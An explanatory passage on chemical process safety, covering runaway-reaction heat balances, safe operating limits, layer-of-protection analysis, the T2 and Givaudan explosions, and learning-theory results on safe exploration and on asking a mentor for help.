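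Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads these studies, reports similar experiments with pairs of expert teams. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The firm considers such gaps small compared with those in the many studies that cover only steady running and skip start-up, shutdown and maintenance. *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (Tew and Bridges, 2017), from the same firm, says that most analyses address less than 10% of the hazards in those phases. The firm has an interest in finding fault with other people's studies, but its concern seems justified. *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (Duguid, 2008) examined 1,000 major incidents and found that 45% happened when the plant was not in normal operation.

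Duguid judged that a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) was absent or unsatisfactory in 38% of the incidents. This figure combines plants that did a poor study with plants that did none, so it doesn't measure how often a HAZOP misses a hazard. The trend is more informative. Between the 1970s and the early 2000s, the share fell from 40% to 15% in the petroleum industry but only from 45% to 43% in the chemical industry. Runaway reactions rose from 32% of the chemical industry's major incidents before 1990 to 47% afterwards.

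The comparisons with real incidents deserve more weight than the comparisons between teams, because only they can reveal hazards that every team missed. They suggest that even a competent study misses about a third of the physical causes of accidents, and a larger share of the human ones. Repeating the study helps. If each study found 95% of the hazardous events, a figure Pilkington assumes for illustration, two independent studies would miss only one in 400. But as Pilkington points out, the first study finds the easy ones, so ICI used more rigorous techniques at each later stage of a project.

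Repeating studies may not be enough if they all miss the same hazards. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that HAZOP and similar tools rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete, particularly where computers are involved. The low score for management and information in the Finnish work fits this criticism. *HAZOP* (Pasman and Rogers) accepts that no study can guarantee completeness, and recommends that plants keep learning from near misses and upsets after they start up. *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP* (Wu and Lind, 2017) lists 17 sources of error and omission. Some, such as outdated drawings or too little time, are management problems. Another is a reaction that nobody on the team understands, and the remedy for that is measurement and calculation.

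### The point of no return

To find out whether a reaction will run away, engineers use a heat balance.

Heat production rises roughly exponentially with temperature. For each kilogram of mixture it is approximately

q = q₀e^((T − T₀)/θ)

where q₀ is the heat production at some reference temperature T₀, and θ is the rise in temperature that multiplies production by e, or about 2.7. Chemists can calculate θ as RT²/E, where R is the gas constant, T is the temperature measured from absolute zero and E is the activation energy, which describes how strongly the reaction responds to heat. A typical activation energy of 100 kilojoules per mole gives a θ of about 10 K at 80°C. (A kelvin, K, is the same size as a degree Celsius.) The reaction then makes twice as much heat for every 7 K of warming.

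Heat removal rises only linearly with temperature. It equals k(T − T_c), where T_c is the coolant's temperature and k is the heat the cooling system removes per kilogram per degree of difference.

The exponential curve for heat production and the straight line for heat removal can cross twice. The lower crossing is stable, because if the mixture warms slightly above it, removal exceeds production and the mixture cools again. Above the upper crossing, production exceeds removal and the gap widens with every further degree, so the mixture keeps heating.

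For example, if a mixture produces 20 watts per kilogram at 80°C, θ is 10 K and the coolant is at 70°C, then the two crossings depend on k.

| k (watts per kilogram per K) | Mixture settles at | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 73.5°C | 91.9°C |
| 2.5 | 74.7°C | 88.2°C |
| 2.1 | 77.2°C | 83.5°C |
| 2.0 | 80.0°C | 80.0°C |
| Below 2.0 | No steady temperature | Runs away from any starting point |

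Suppose that mineral scale slowly coats the cooling jacket and reduces k from 3.0 to 2.1. The operators see the mixture run less than four degrees warmer. Meanwhile, the point of no return drops by more than eight degrees, so the margin between it and the mixture's temperature shrinks from 18 degrees to six. If the cooling then falls by slightly more than another 5%, the mixture has no steady temperature, although the plant's log up to that day would show a process running slightly warm.

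The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov worked out the critical condition in 1928. At k = 2.0 the line just touches the curve, so the two have the same height and the same slope. Equal heights mean that q = k(T − T_c). The slope of the curve is q/θ and the slope of the line is k, so equal slopes mean that q/θ = k. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

T − T_c = θ

So a mixture can hold a stable temperature at most θ above that of its coolant, here 10 K. A reactor that needs coolant 40 K colder than its mixture to hold its temperature is already beyond the stable range. A small rise in temperature then increases heat production more than heat removal, and only a control system that keeps adjusting the cooling can hold the mixture there.

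T2's reactor was probably in this position. Boiling water in its jacket, at about 100°C, cooled the mixture, which was at about 177°C. With an activation energy of 100 kilojoules per mole, θ at the mixture's temperature would be about 17 K, far less than the 77 K difference between the mixture and the water. The actual activation energy may have been different, but it would have to be very low for θ to reach 77 K.

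### From one litre to 2,450 gallons

A mixture that is stable in a flask can be unstable in a large industrial vessel. Each litre produces the same amount of heat in both, but heat escapes through the walls, and a larger vessel has less wall area per litre.

As a vessel of fixed shape gets larger, its volume grows with the cube of its width and its wall area with the square. Wall area per litre is therefore inversely proportional to the cube root of the volume. T2 went from one litre to 2,450 gallons (9,274 litres). The cube root of 9,274 is about 21, so a larger vessel of the same shape would have about one twenty-first of the cooling area per litre.

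In the example above, a well-cooled one-litre vessel might have a k of 20. The mixture would settle at 70.4°C, less than half a degree above the coolant, and the point of no return would be 119°C. A chemist could easily conclude that the reaction gives off hardly any heat. In a 2,450-gallon vessel of the same shape, k would be 0.95, less than half the minimum at which the mixture can hold a steady temperature.

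Designers can recover some of the loss with cooling coils, stronger stirring or colder water if they know they need to. MFG Chemical went from a 30-gallon test reactor to a 4,000-gallon one. On the same assumption about shape, that reduces the cooling area per gallon by a factor of five. The Board found that the company had not appreciated how much harder it would be to remove heat from the larger reactor.

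### How hot can the mixture get?

A batch has a limited supply of reactants, which Semenov's criterion ignores. That supply limits how hot a runaway can get, and engineers can calculate the maximum temperature without knowing how fast the reaction goes.

Engineers start from the adiabatic temperature rise, which is how much the mixture would warm if all the reactants reacted and no heat escaped. It equals the heat released per kilogram divided by the heat capacity, which is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. If a reaction releases 300 kJ/kg and the heat capacity is 2 kJ/(kg·K), the rise is 300/2 = 150 K.

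When cooling fails partway through a batch, only the reactants that have not yet reacted can add heat. The maximum temperature is therefore the working temperature plus the unreacted share times the adiabatic rise. If the process runs at 80°C and 60% of the reactant is unreacted when the cooling stops, the mixture can reach 80 + 0.6 × 150 = 170°C. If a decomposition reaction becomes dangerous at 130°C, the process is unsafe, because the intended reaction alone can heat the mixture 40 degrees past that point. The decomposition would then add more heat.

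With 30% unreacted, the peak is 80 + 0.3 × 150 = 125°C, just below the 130°C limit. The largest unreacted share that keeps the peak within that limit is (130 − 80)/150, or one third. That leaves little room for error, since a share of 35% would take the mixture to 132.5°C. Engineers often keep the unreacted share low by adding one of the reactants slowly, so that most of it reacts as it arrives, and by stopping the feed if the cooling fails.

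Running the process cooler can make it more dangerous. At 70°C the reaction is slower, so more of the reactant may build up before it reacts. If the unreacted share rises to 50%, the peak temperature becomes 70 + 75 = 145°C, which is 20 degrees higher than in the warmer process.

The figure of 130°C also needs a definition, because decomposition happens very slowly at lower temperatures and speeds up as the mixture warms. Engineers therefore calculate how long a mixture that loses no heat would take to run away. This time is approximately cθ/q, where c is the heat capacity, and engineers commonly call a temperature dangerous if the time is less than 24 hours. At 130°C, with an activation energy of 100 kilojoules per mole, a mixture would run away in 24 hours if it made only 0.31 watts per kilogram, about a quarter of the heat that a resting human body makes per kilogram. At 170°C the same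 mixture would run away in about two hours.

### Making it happen in a few grams

A laboratory gets these numbers by letting the runaway happen in a sample small enough to contain. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Batch Reactor Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour Facility* (2025) describes how the instruments work. They heat the sample by a small step, let it settle, and check whether it keeps warming by itself. If it doesn't, they heat it by another step. Once the sample begins to heat itself, they stop the stepwise heating, keep heat from escaping, and record temperature and pressure until the reaction is complete.

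Preventing heat loss makes a small sample behave like the contents of a large vessel. The total temperature rise shows how much heat the reaction releases, and the speed of the rise at each temperature gives q and θ. The pressure readings help engineers decide how large a relief device should be and when it should open.

One of the Board's tests of the T2 recipe used less than 49 grams of mixture, including about five grams of sodium, in a 116-millilitre cell inside a strong outer vessel. T2 never ran this experiment, which would have needed only a few spoonfuls of material. The sample reached 1,222°F (661°C) and 1,788 pounds per square inch before the cell burst. T2's reactor had a maximum working pressure of 600 pounds per square inch.

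The test setup affects the result. In the Board's first tests with the same kind of cell, the cell was open to the outer vessel, so some of the liquid evaporated and carried heat away. The samples peaked at about 700°F and less than 100 pounds per square inch. Anyone who ran only those tests would have discovered the second reaction but badly underestimated it.

The container matters too, because it absorbs some of the heat. In the example with 60% of the reactant unreacted, suppose the container absorbs as much heat as the sample does. The temperature then rises by 45 K instead of 90 K, and the sample peaks at 125°C, below the point at which the decomposition becomes dangerous. An analyst can correct the temperature rise from the first reaction afterwards by doubling it, but the test would not reveal the decomposition unless somebody continued to heat the sample.

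Laboratories can also apply a simpler rule. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading* advises staying at least 100°C below the temperature at which a known dangerous reaction begins. For T2's mixture, the limit would have been about 100°C. A reaction with an activation energy of 100 kilojoules per mole goes about 900 times more slowly at 100°C than at 200°C, so the rule leaves a large margin for measurement errors.

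T2 could hardly have followed this rule with its existing recipe. Sodium melts at about 98°C, and the operators had to heat the mixture to about 149°C before turning off the heat. The company would have needed a different solvent, or strong evidence that its cooling and pressure relief could prevent the second reaction.

### When the calculation fails

Calculating a danger in advance requires knowing which variables matter. At Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania, the danger depended on concentration as well as temperature. The company made hydroxylamine, which can decompose explosively when concentrated, and concentrated it by distillation. In February 1999, during the company's first full-sized batch, several hundred pounds exploded and killed five people. A temperature limit based on tests of a weaker solution would have been little use. The manufacturer's safety data sheet already warned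 of fire and explosion at high concentrations, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the company had not systematically evaluated the hazard.

Operators must also be able to measure those variables in the running plant. Temperature is easy to measure, but no simple instrument shows the unreacted share. Operators usually estimate it from how much reactant they have added and how much heat the reaction has released. This estimate can be badly wrong if the stirrer stops, because the reactants may then build up in separate layers while the thermometer shows a normal 80°C. In the example, if none of the reactant has reacted when somebody restarts the stirrer, and the cooling can't keep up, the mixture could reach 80 + 150 = 230°C. A HAZOP should identify this hazard under "no stirring", and the Board lists stirrer failure among the common causes of runaway reactions.

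The most serious failure is to overlook a reaction. Suppose the engineers in the example did not know about the decomposition at 130°C, and their vessel could withstand 200°C. They would calculate the same peak of 170°C, compare it with 200°C and approve the process. Measuring the intended reaction more precisely would make them more confident without revealing the mistake.

A laboratory can reduce this risk by heating the whole mixture well beyond the highest temperature it expects, and by testing the ingredients in smaller combinations. The Board did both with T2's recipe, testing the sodium and the solvent without the third ingredient. But if rust, cleaning fluid or the wrong raw material could start a different reaction in the plant, the laboratory will find that reaction only if somebody thinks to add the substance to a sample.

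## How do plants turn a known danger into limits and layers of protection?

To keep a mixture that decomposes at 130°C from reaching that temperature, engineers have to turn the figure into limits that operators and control systems can act on, and add safeguards in case the process passes a limit anyway. The conditions inside the limits are called the safe operating envelope, and the company may run the plant only within it.

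### Operating ranges, safe limits and ratings

A plant usually has three boundaries for each important variable, such as the temperature in a reactor. The innermost is the normal operating range, say 100 to 120°C, which the company chooses for quality and output as well as safety. If the temperature leaves this range, the operators and the control system try to bring it back. The outermost is the design limit of the equipment, such as the manufacturer's maximum rated pressure for a vessel.

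The safe operating limit lies between them. At this limit, people stop normal work and take a safety action the company chose in advance, such as shutting down the process or evacuating the building. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) gives the definition from the American chemical industry's guidelines, under which operators also stop trying to fix the problem. They then don't have to decide under pressure whether they face ordinary trouble or an emergency.

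The safe limit for connected equipment depends on its weakest part. Louisiana Law Blog gives the example of a vessel rated for 250 pounds per square inch. Its safe limit must be below 250, and if it shares a circuit with a stronger vessel, the limit for the whole circuit must be below 250 too.

### How wide should the margin be?

The margin has to cover how far the process can move before the safety action takes effect, plus any error in the instrument. If the process approaches the design limit at speed r, the action takes time t and the instrument may be wrong by e, then

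safe limit = design limit − rt − e

In 2005 petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in England and its vapour exploded. British regulators and companies then drew up *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which calculates shut-off and alarm levels for several tanks. One tank is 20 metres high, holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, so its level can rise four centimetres a minute. The automatic shut-off takes two minutes to stop the flow, including time to close a second valve if the first attempt fails, so it must act eight centimetres below the top, at 19.92 metres. An alarm that gives the operator five minutes to stop the flow is set another 20 centimetres lower, at 19.72 metres.

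These are minimum margins. If the gauge might read three centimetres low, both settings would have to be three centimetres lower, and waves or warming of the fuel could require more. Slow responses also reduce the usable storage space. Another company in the same guidance had no automatic shut-off, so it timed its emergency drills and allowed ten minutes for each step, which required a margin of 40 centimetres per step.

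A tank is an easy case because the pump limits how fast it can fill. A runaway reaction speeds up as it heats, so the same margin in degrees leaves less time at higher temperatures. The mixture from the earlier heat balance produces 20 watts per kilogram at 80°C and has a θ of 10 K. If its heat capacity is 2 kJ/(kg·K) and all cooling stops at 80°C, the formula cθ/q gives about 17 minutes until it runs away. The time falls to six minutes at 90°C and just over two at 100°C. If the operators need ten minutes to stop the reaction, the safe limit can be no higher than 85°C, even if the vessel could withstand 200°C.

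### What the American rule requires

The main American regulation on chemical accidents, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, dates from 1992. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires employers to record safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and to evaluate the consequences of going outside them, including the effects on employees. A separate clause requires written procedures that give operating limits and the steps to avoid or correct a deviation.

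The regulation doesn't say how to derive the limits. SAFTENG's *Difference in PSI safe upper lower design limits and SOPs operating limits*, advice from a safety consultancy, interprets the "safe limits" as the design limits of the equipment. A company that follows this reading can copy the limits from the vessel's nameplate without considering what the chemicals might do.

Auditors find many poor tables of operating limits. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* describes tables that omit critical variables, even reactor temperature, often because nobody compared them with the hazard study. Others list a relief valve opening as the consequence of high pressure, when they should list what happens if the valve can't relieve the pressure.

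The regulation also covers only certain flammable materials and listed chemicals, mostly above set quantities. It leaves out many substances that become dangerous only through a reaction. In 2002 the CSB recommended closing this gap. By its 2026 report, it had investigated 15 further incidents, including T2, that involved chemicals outside the rules and killed 31 people in total.

### Multiplying the layers

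A layer of protection is a safeguard that can stop an accident by itself, whether or not the other safeguards work. Engineers commonly use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how many layers a plant needs. AIChE traces the method to a 1997 conference and a book published in 2001. LOPA uses the same multiplication as the near-miss calculation, but starts from an estimate of how often an initiating event, such as a loss of cooling, will happen. Engineers can therefore use it before anything has gone wrong.

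If cooling fails once in ten years, and there are two independent layers that each fail one time in 100 when called on, the accident frequency is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year

or once in 100,000 years. The company compares this with a target. If its target is once in a million years, it needs a further layer that fails no more than one time in ten. When several initiating events can lead to the same accident, their frequencies have to be added together.

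Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) sets four conditions for counting a safeguard as a layer of protection. The safeguard must be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers. It must be big, fast and strong enough for the job. The company must maintain it, and evidence must support the failure probability that the analyst uses.

### Layers that fail together

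The calculation depends most on the layers failing independently. Suppose both layers in the example still fail one time in 100, but some of these failures have a common cause, such as a faulty gauge that sends the same wrong reading to both. The layers will then fail together more often than the one time in 10,000 expected if their failures were independent.

| How the layers fail | Chance that both fail | Accident frequency |
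|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 100,000 years |
| A tenth of each layer's failures are shared | About 1 in 900 | Once in about 9,000 years |
| Half of each layer's failures are shared | About 1 in 200 | Once in about 2,000 years |
| The gauge's failure is also the initiating event | Certain | Once in 10 years |

If half the failures are shared, adding a third layer that uses the same gauge hardly helps, because all three still fail together one time in 200. In the last row, the layers have already failed by the time the plant needs them.

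Real studies contain this mistake. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 studies that British fuel-storage companies had submitted after Buncefield. Many failed to show that their layers were independent, and the same level gauge or controller often seemed to serve more than one layer. One company counted a failure of its tank gauge as an initiating event and then counted the same gauge's alarm as protection against overfilling.

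The same company multiplied its risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. Together these credits made the risk look ten times smaller, and Chambers and colleagues considered both inappropriate. The reviewers knew the sites only from documents, so some layers may have been more separate than they appeared. But only one of the 15 studies tested how much its answer depended on its assumptions, and none explained how its team had looked for initiating events. A LOPA, like a precursor analysis, assigns a frequency of zero to any accident that nobody has listed.

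### Keeping the layers reliable

Engineers grade automatic safety systems by safety integrity level, or SIL. A SIL 1 system fails between one time in ten and one time in 100 when called on. Each higher level, up to SIL 4, is ten times more reliable and requires more rigorous design, testing and maintenance. In the example, if one layer already exists and the target is once in 100,000 years, the second layer may fail no more than one time in 100, so the company needs a SIL 2 system.

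Under the British fuel-storage guidance, large petrol tanks should have an overfill system that meets at least SIL 1 and is physically and electrically separate from the ordinary gauge. An alarm that relies on an operator counts for much less risk reduction. Unless the company has designed and assessed the whole arrangement to the formal standard, the analyst must assume that it fails at least one time in ten, however good the sensor is.

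A shutdown system may go years without acting, and a valve can seize in that time without anyone noticing. Technicians therefore run proof tests, in which they trigger the system and repair whatever has failed. If hidden faults arise at a rate of λ a year and the tests are T years apart, a fault lasts T/2 years on average before a test finds it, so the average chance that the system is out of order is about λT/2. With one hidden fault in 50 years and a test every year, that chance is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01, which just meets SIL 2. If the company tests only every five years, the chance rises to 0.05, and the same equipment drops to SIL 1.

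A proof test only shows whether a device still works as designed, so a relief valve may open at exactly the right pressure in every test and still be too small.

### Fewer hazards, and fewer surprises

Companies can also remove some of the danger instead of guarding against it, an approach called inherently safer design. OSHA, which enforces the American rule, suggests in its *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* that firms order smaller shipments and keep only the stock they need. Firms that can't do this can spread their stock over several places, so that a release in one can't set off a release in another. Having less material reduces the damage any accident can do, even one that nobody foresaw. A limit or a shutdown system can't guarantee that. But having less material may bring new risks. Smaller shipments, for example, mean more deliveries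 and more chances of a spill during unloading.

Limits and layers are valid only for the plant the engineers analysed. The American rule therefore requires management of change, a written procedure for reviewing changes to chemicals, equipment or methods before they happen. The company must set out the technical reason for the change and its effect on safety, say who may authorise it, and train the people it affects. The company doesn't need a review to replace a part with one that meets the same specification. But OSHA warns that even swapping a steel valve for a brass one may affect how people should run the process.

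### The explosion at Givaudan

On 12 November 2024 a reactor burst at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two employees and seriously injuring three. D.D. Williamson, a subsidiary of the Swiss company Givaudan, ran the plant. Workers heated sugar syrup with small amounts of other ingredients until it reached the right colour. Some of the sugar decomposed, giving off heat and carbon dioxide, and a vent valve released gas and water vapour to hold the pressure steady.

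The manufacturer had rated Reactor 6 for 75 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure) at 355°F (179°C). The plant used these ratings as its safe operating limits and told operators to evacuate if they couldn't control the reaction and the pressure approached its limit. The last safeguard, an emergency relief valve, opened only when the pressure reached that same limit.

The recipe called for 300°F and 12 psig, apparently well within the limits. But when the US Chemical Safety Board had the same ingredients heated in a closed laboratory vessel, the largest release of heat began at 243°F (117°C), 57°F below the recipe temperature. The temperature rose by 284°F and the pressure reached 1,509 psig. A further test showed that the sugar syrup alone could produce a similar rise in temperature and pressure.

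The plant had made this product without trouble since at least 2012, including at least four times in Reactor 6 in the previous month. In those batches, water evaporated from the mixture and left through the open vent, carrying heat away. Managers and operators didn't know that the reaction could run away if the vent closed.

At 2:39 p.m. the vent valve closed without a command. A minute later the control system signalled it to open fully, but it stayed shut. Steam kept heating the reactor for about eight minutes because the mixture had not yet reached 300°F. By the time it did, the pressure was about 34 psig. Cooling water then briefly slowed the temperature rise. A technician tried to turn the valve with a wrench but couldn't.

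The pressure took 15 minutes to climb 63 psi from the set point to the limit of 75 psig, which it reached at 2:54:04. The relief valve opened and the pressure fell for a moment, then climbed faster than before. About three and a half minutes later, after the instruments had recorded 237 psig, 162 psi above the limit, the reactor burst. The blast threw its 2,000-pound shell 245 feet into a residential yard.

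Neither limit had an alarm, and key operators did not know the limits or what to do when the reactor exceeded them. Six people, including the two who died, were in the control room, 40 feet from the reactor. Some were still looking for the fault when the blast collapsed the room. Evacuating at 75 psig would have given them about three and a half minutes to get out, though it would not have saved the reactor.

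The CSB never established why the valve stuck. The manufacturer had designed the valve to open if it lost its air supply, and the part that passed commands to it was missing after the explosion.

### What the plant had forgotten

The plant had come close to discovering the danger 12 years earlier. An explosion in 2003 had killed a worker there, and the company held a HAZOP in 2008 on the CSB's recommendation. The team listed a blocked vent valve as a cause of high pressure, but not the decomposition of sugar. The team also recommended investigating a reaction between two ingredients of a different product.

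When the company ran those tests in 2012, the product's mixture heated itself in a closed container and produced a great deal of gas. A consultant advised larger relief valves for the two reactors that made the product, and in 2013 the company fitted valves about two and a half times as large as the old ones. But it didn't identify the ingredient responsible, and it assumed that only this product could react that way. The CSB later concluded that the cause was sugar, which the plant also used in its other caramel colourings.

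The company then lost this knowledge. An instruction to add the new relief valve to the HAZOP stayed open, nobody wrote a change review for the second reactor, and the engineering manager who had led the tests left in 2017. When the company installed Reactor 6 in 2021, the designers copied Reactor 2's small relief valve, for which the plant had no design calculations. The change review for Reactor 6 identified a need for a hazard analysis, but the company decided it could do without one because the design was a copy. By then it had also begun using Reactor 2, without any review, to make the product from the 2012 tests.

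An inherently safer change had made this easier. In 2007 the plant cut its stock of ammonia solution below the threshold for a federal rule. That reduced one hazard, but it also ended the legal duty to review the plant's hazards every five years, and the company did no further hazard analysis of its existing reactors after 2008.

The relief valve would have needed to be about four times larger to prevent the explosion. According to the CSB's modelling, the plant could also have removed the valve and relied on the rupture disk in front of it, which had a wider opening.

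A LOPA might not have helped. Suppose an analyst had assumed that the vent would stick shut once in ten years, that the cooling would then fail one time in ten, and the pressure relief one time in 100. The estimate would have been one explosion in 10,000 years. On the day, the cooling water flowed and the relief valve opened. The two systems had separate equipment, but neither was powerful enough, because the plant had sized both without knowing about the runaway reaction. Both were therefore almost certain to fail in this event, which gives an explosion about every ten years.

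### An envelope with too few variables

Lowering the temperature limit alone could not have solved the problem. A limit below 243°F would have ruled out the recipe, which needed 300°F. Above 243°F, the same temperature could be safe or dangerous depending on how fast heat was leaving the reactor. The reactor ordinarily worked at 300°F with the vent open, but with the vent shut it passed through that temperature ten minutes before it burst, when both readings were still well inside the limits. An operating envelope defined by too few variables can therefore include conditions that lead to a catastrophe.

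In the earlier heat balance, the point of no return depended on both temperature and k, the rate at which the cooling removes heat. The plant's limits covered temperature and pressure, but not k or anything like it. The plant also recorded only the commands sent to the vent valve, not the valve's actual position. A position sensor could have triggered a rule to shut off the steam and start the cooling whenever the valve's position didn't match the command. The rule would have taken effect at about 2:40 p.m., 14 minutes before the pressure reached its limit, and might have prevented the runaway.

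Companies can't simply add every variable they can measure. Ten variables that can each be low, normal or high have 59,049 combinations, and a plant will have tried very few of them. The records of earlier batches wouldn't have shown which variable was missing either, because the vent had worked properly in those batches. Somebody had to find it by asking where the heat was going and what would happen if it could no longer get out.

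## Can a learner find the dangerous region from safe data alone?

No algorithm can work out from records of safe operation alone where the danger starts. Any method that keeps a learner safe must therefore add information from another source.

### Two worlds with the same records

Sodium and diglyme react violently above 390°F, as they did at T2 Laboratories. T2's 110 laboratory batches never went above 380°F, so their records would have been identical if the mixture were harmless at higher temperatures and a batch at 400°F simply finished sooner.

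An algorithm that has only those records must therefore behave the same way in both worlds. If it runs a batch at 400°F, it causes an explosion in the dangerous world, and if it never does, it needlessly gives up faster production in the harmless one. Choosing at random doesn't help, because an algorithm that tries 400°F with 10% probability has a 10% chance of causing the explosion in the dangerous world.

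Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call a version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and cannot tell which is which.

The problem remains even if the learner can abstain. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider a learner that sees an input in each round and either abstains, which scores 0, or acts. Acting on the most familiar input scores 1. Suppose there are 100 rounds and every input is 100 units from the most familiar one. Acting on these inputs still scores 1 in the harmless world, but in the dangerous world the score falls by 1 for each unit of distance, to −99.

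If a coin toss decides which world the learner is in, a learner that never acts misses 100 points in the harmless world and none in the dangerous one, an average of 50. A learner that acts even once loses 99 points in the dangerous world, an average of 49.5. Liaw and Plaut proved that with T rounds at distance T, the average loss grows in proportion to T whatever the learner does, so no learner can guarantee that its loss per round shrinks towards zero.

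Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that a learner can recover from any mistake, for instance because someone resets it after each attempt. That assumption fails when a mistake can be catastrophic. Designers who know the safe limits can build them into the learner instead. Those who don't may still know how quickly conditions can worsen, or have access to people who know what is safe.

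### A limit on how fast conditions can change

An engineer who knows the most that changing a setting can increase the danger can certify settings that nobody has tried. Suppose a reactor's peak temperature is 20 degrees below its limit, and each extra unit of feed can raise the peak by at most 4 degrees. Then any feed rate within 20/4 = 5 units of the current one is safe. If the engineer raises the feed rate by 5 units and finds a margin of 12 degrees, a further increase of up to 12/4 = 3 units is also safe.

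Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It looks for the setting with the best performance while keeping performance above a threshold h. It starts from at least one safe setting and fits a statistical model to its measurements, which gives a cautious lower estimate ℓ(x) of the performance at each setting x. If performance can change by at most L per unit of distance, the algorithm adds a new setting x′ to its safe set when

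ℓ(x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h

for some x already in the set. It then measures a setting in the set that might be the best one or might allow the set to grow.

Sui and colleagues proved that SafeOpt converges to the best setting it can safely reach, and tested it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. Other researchers have used it and its variants to tune robots and brain stimulators. However, SafeOpt may not find the best setting overall. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) notes that an algorithm of this kind may never reach a safe region that is separate from the one where it started.

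The method fails if a second reaction starts abruptly. Suppose one starts three units from the present feed rate and raises the peak temperature by 800 degrees within one unit. The engineer who assumed 4 degrees per unit has certified five units, so the reactor can explode inside the certified range even though every measurement was correct. An engineer who allowed for 800 degrees per unit would be safe, but could certify only 0.025 units with a 20-degree margin, so the learner could hardly change the feed rate.

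Estimating the slope from safe data can be just as misleading. In the earlier heat balance, reducing the cooling coefficient k from 3.0 to 2.5 made the mixture only 1.2 degrees warmer, a slope of 2.4 degrees per unit. At that slope, a 20-degree margin would allow k to fall by about eight units, which is more than its starting value, but the mixture runs away as soon as k falls below 2.0.

The same difficulty arises in SafeOpt. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that the maximum slope is usually unknown, and that a worst-case value is typically so large that the safe set cannot expand. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, add that estimating the slope takes measurements, which would already have to be safe.

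Fiedler and colleagues also found that people who implemented SafeOpt had replaced its proper error margins with rules of thumb. The proper margins were often too wide to allow any exploration, and they depended on an unknown quantity. To test the effect of this substitution, the researchers generated a random function, gave the algorithm a correct bound on the function's slope and ran it 10,000 times from safe starting points. With a common rule of thumb, the algorithm tried unsafe settings in 2,862 runs. The researchers proposed a version whose safety depends only on bounds on the slope and the measurement noise.

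*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice while they depend on an assumed bound for the RKHS norm. This norm, which is unknown, measures how rough a function is as a whole. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data, deliberately on the high side, and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. Users therefore no longer have to guess a bound they could rarely justify. But measurements from the safe side of a jump in the function do not reveal the jump, so the guarantee must still rest on assumptions about how the function behaves beyond the data.

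### Someone to ask

A learner that doesn't know whether an action is safe can ask somebody who does. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when this is enough. In each of T rounds, the learner receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiplying these chances gives the chance of avoiding it in all T rounds.

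The learner's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through the run without a catastrophe minus the learner's chance of doing so. The learner never observes these chances, since in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened. Plaut, Zhu and Russell wanted both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero as runs get longer.

The main assumption, local generalisation, is that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. Reusing the action adds at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs to the chance of catastrophe. If L is 0.01 per unit and the nearest input the mentor has answered is 0.2 units away, the added risk is at most 0.002.

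This assumption isn't enough by itself. In the worst case, a learner that asks its mentor for help in a share of rounds that shrinks towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the range of inputs into many narrow sections and uses a separate coin toss to decide which of two actions is safe in each, so an answer in one section gives no information about any other.

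For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections get no question, and the learner guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong action adds about one in 40,000 to the risk on average, because local generalisation limits the added risk in such a narrow section. But the learner takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of getting through the run without a catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

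The positive theorem shows that the learner can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. "Start the cooling above a certain temperature" is such a family, because its rules differ only in that temperature. The family must have a finite VC dimension, which measures how many cases its rules can decide independently, and the inputs must not be too concentrated on a few points. If the family meets a stricter condition, the learner can also succeed when an adversary chooses the inputs.

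The algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight, queries the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of policies that don't match the mentor's answers. This keeps the number of wrong actions small. It also queries the mentor whenever the current input is too far from every input for which the mentor has recommended the proposed action, which limits the risk from each wrong action. The total added risk is at most the number of wrong actions times the greatest risk from any one of them, and by the theorem this bound goes to zero as T grows.

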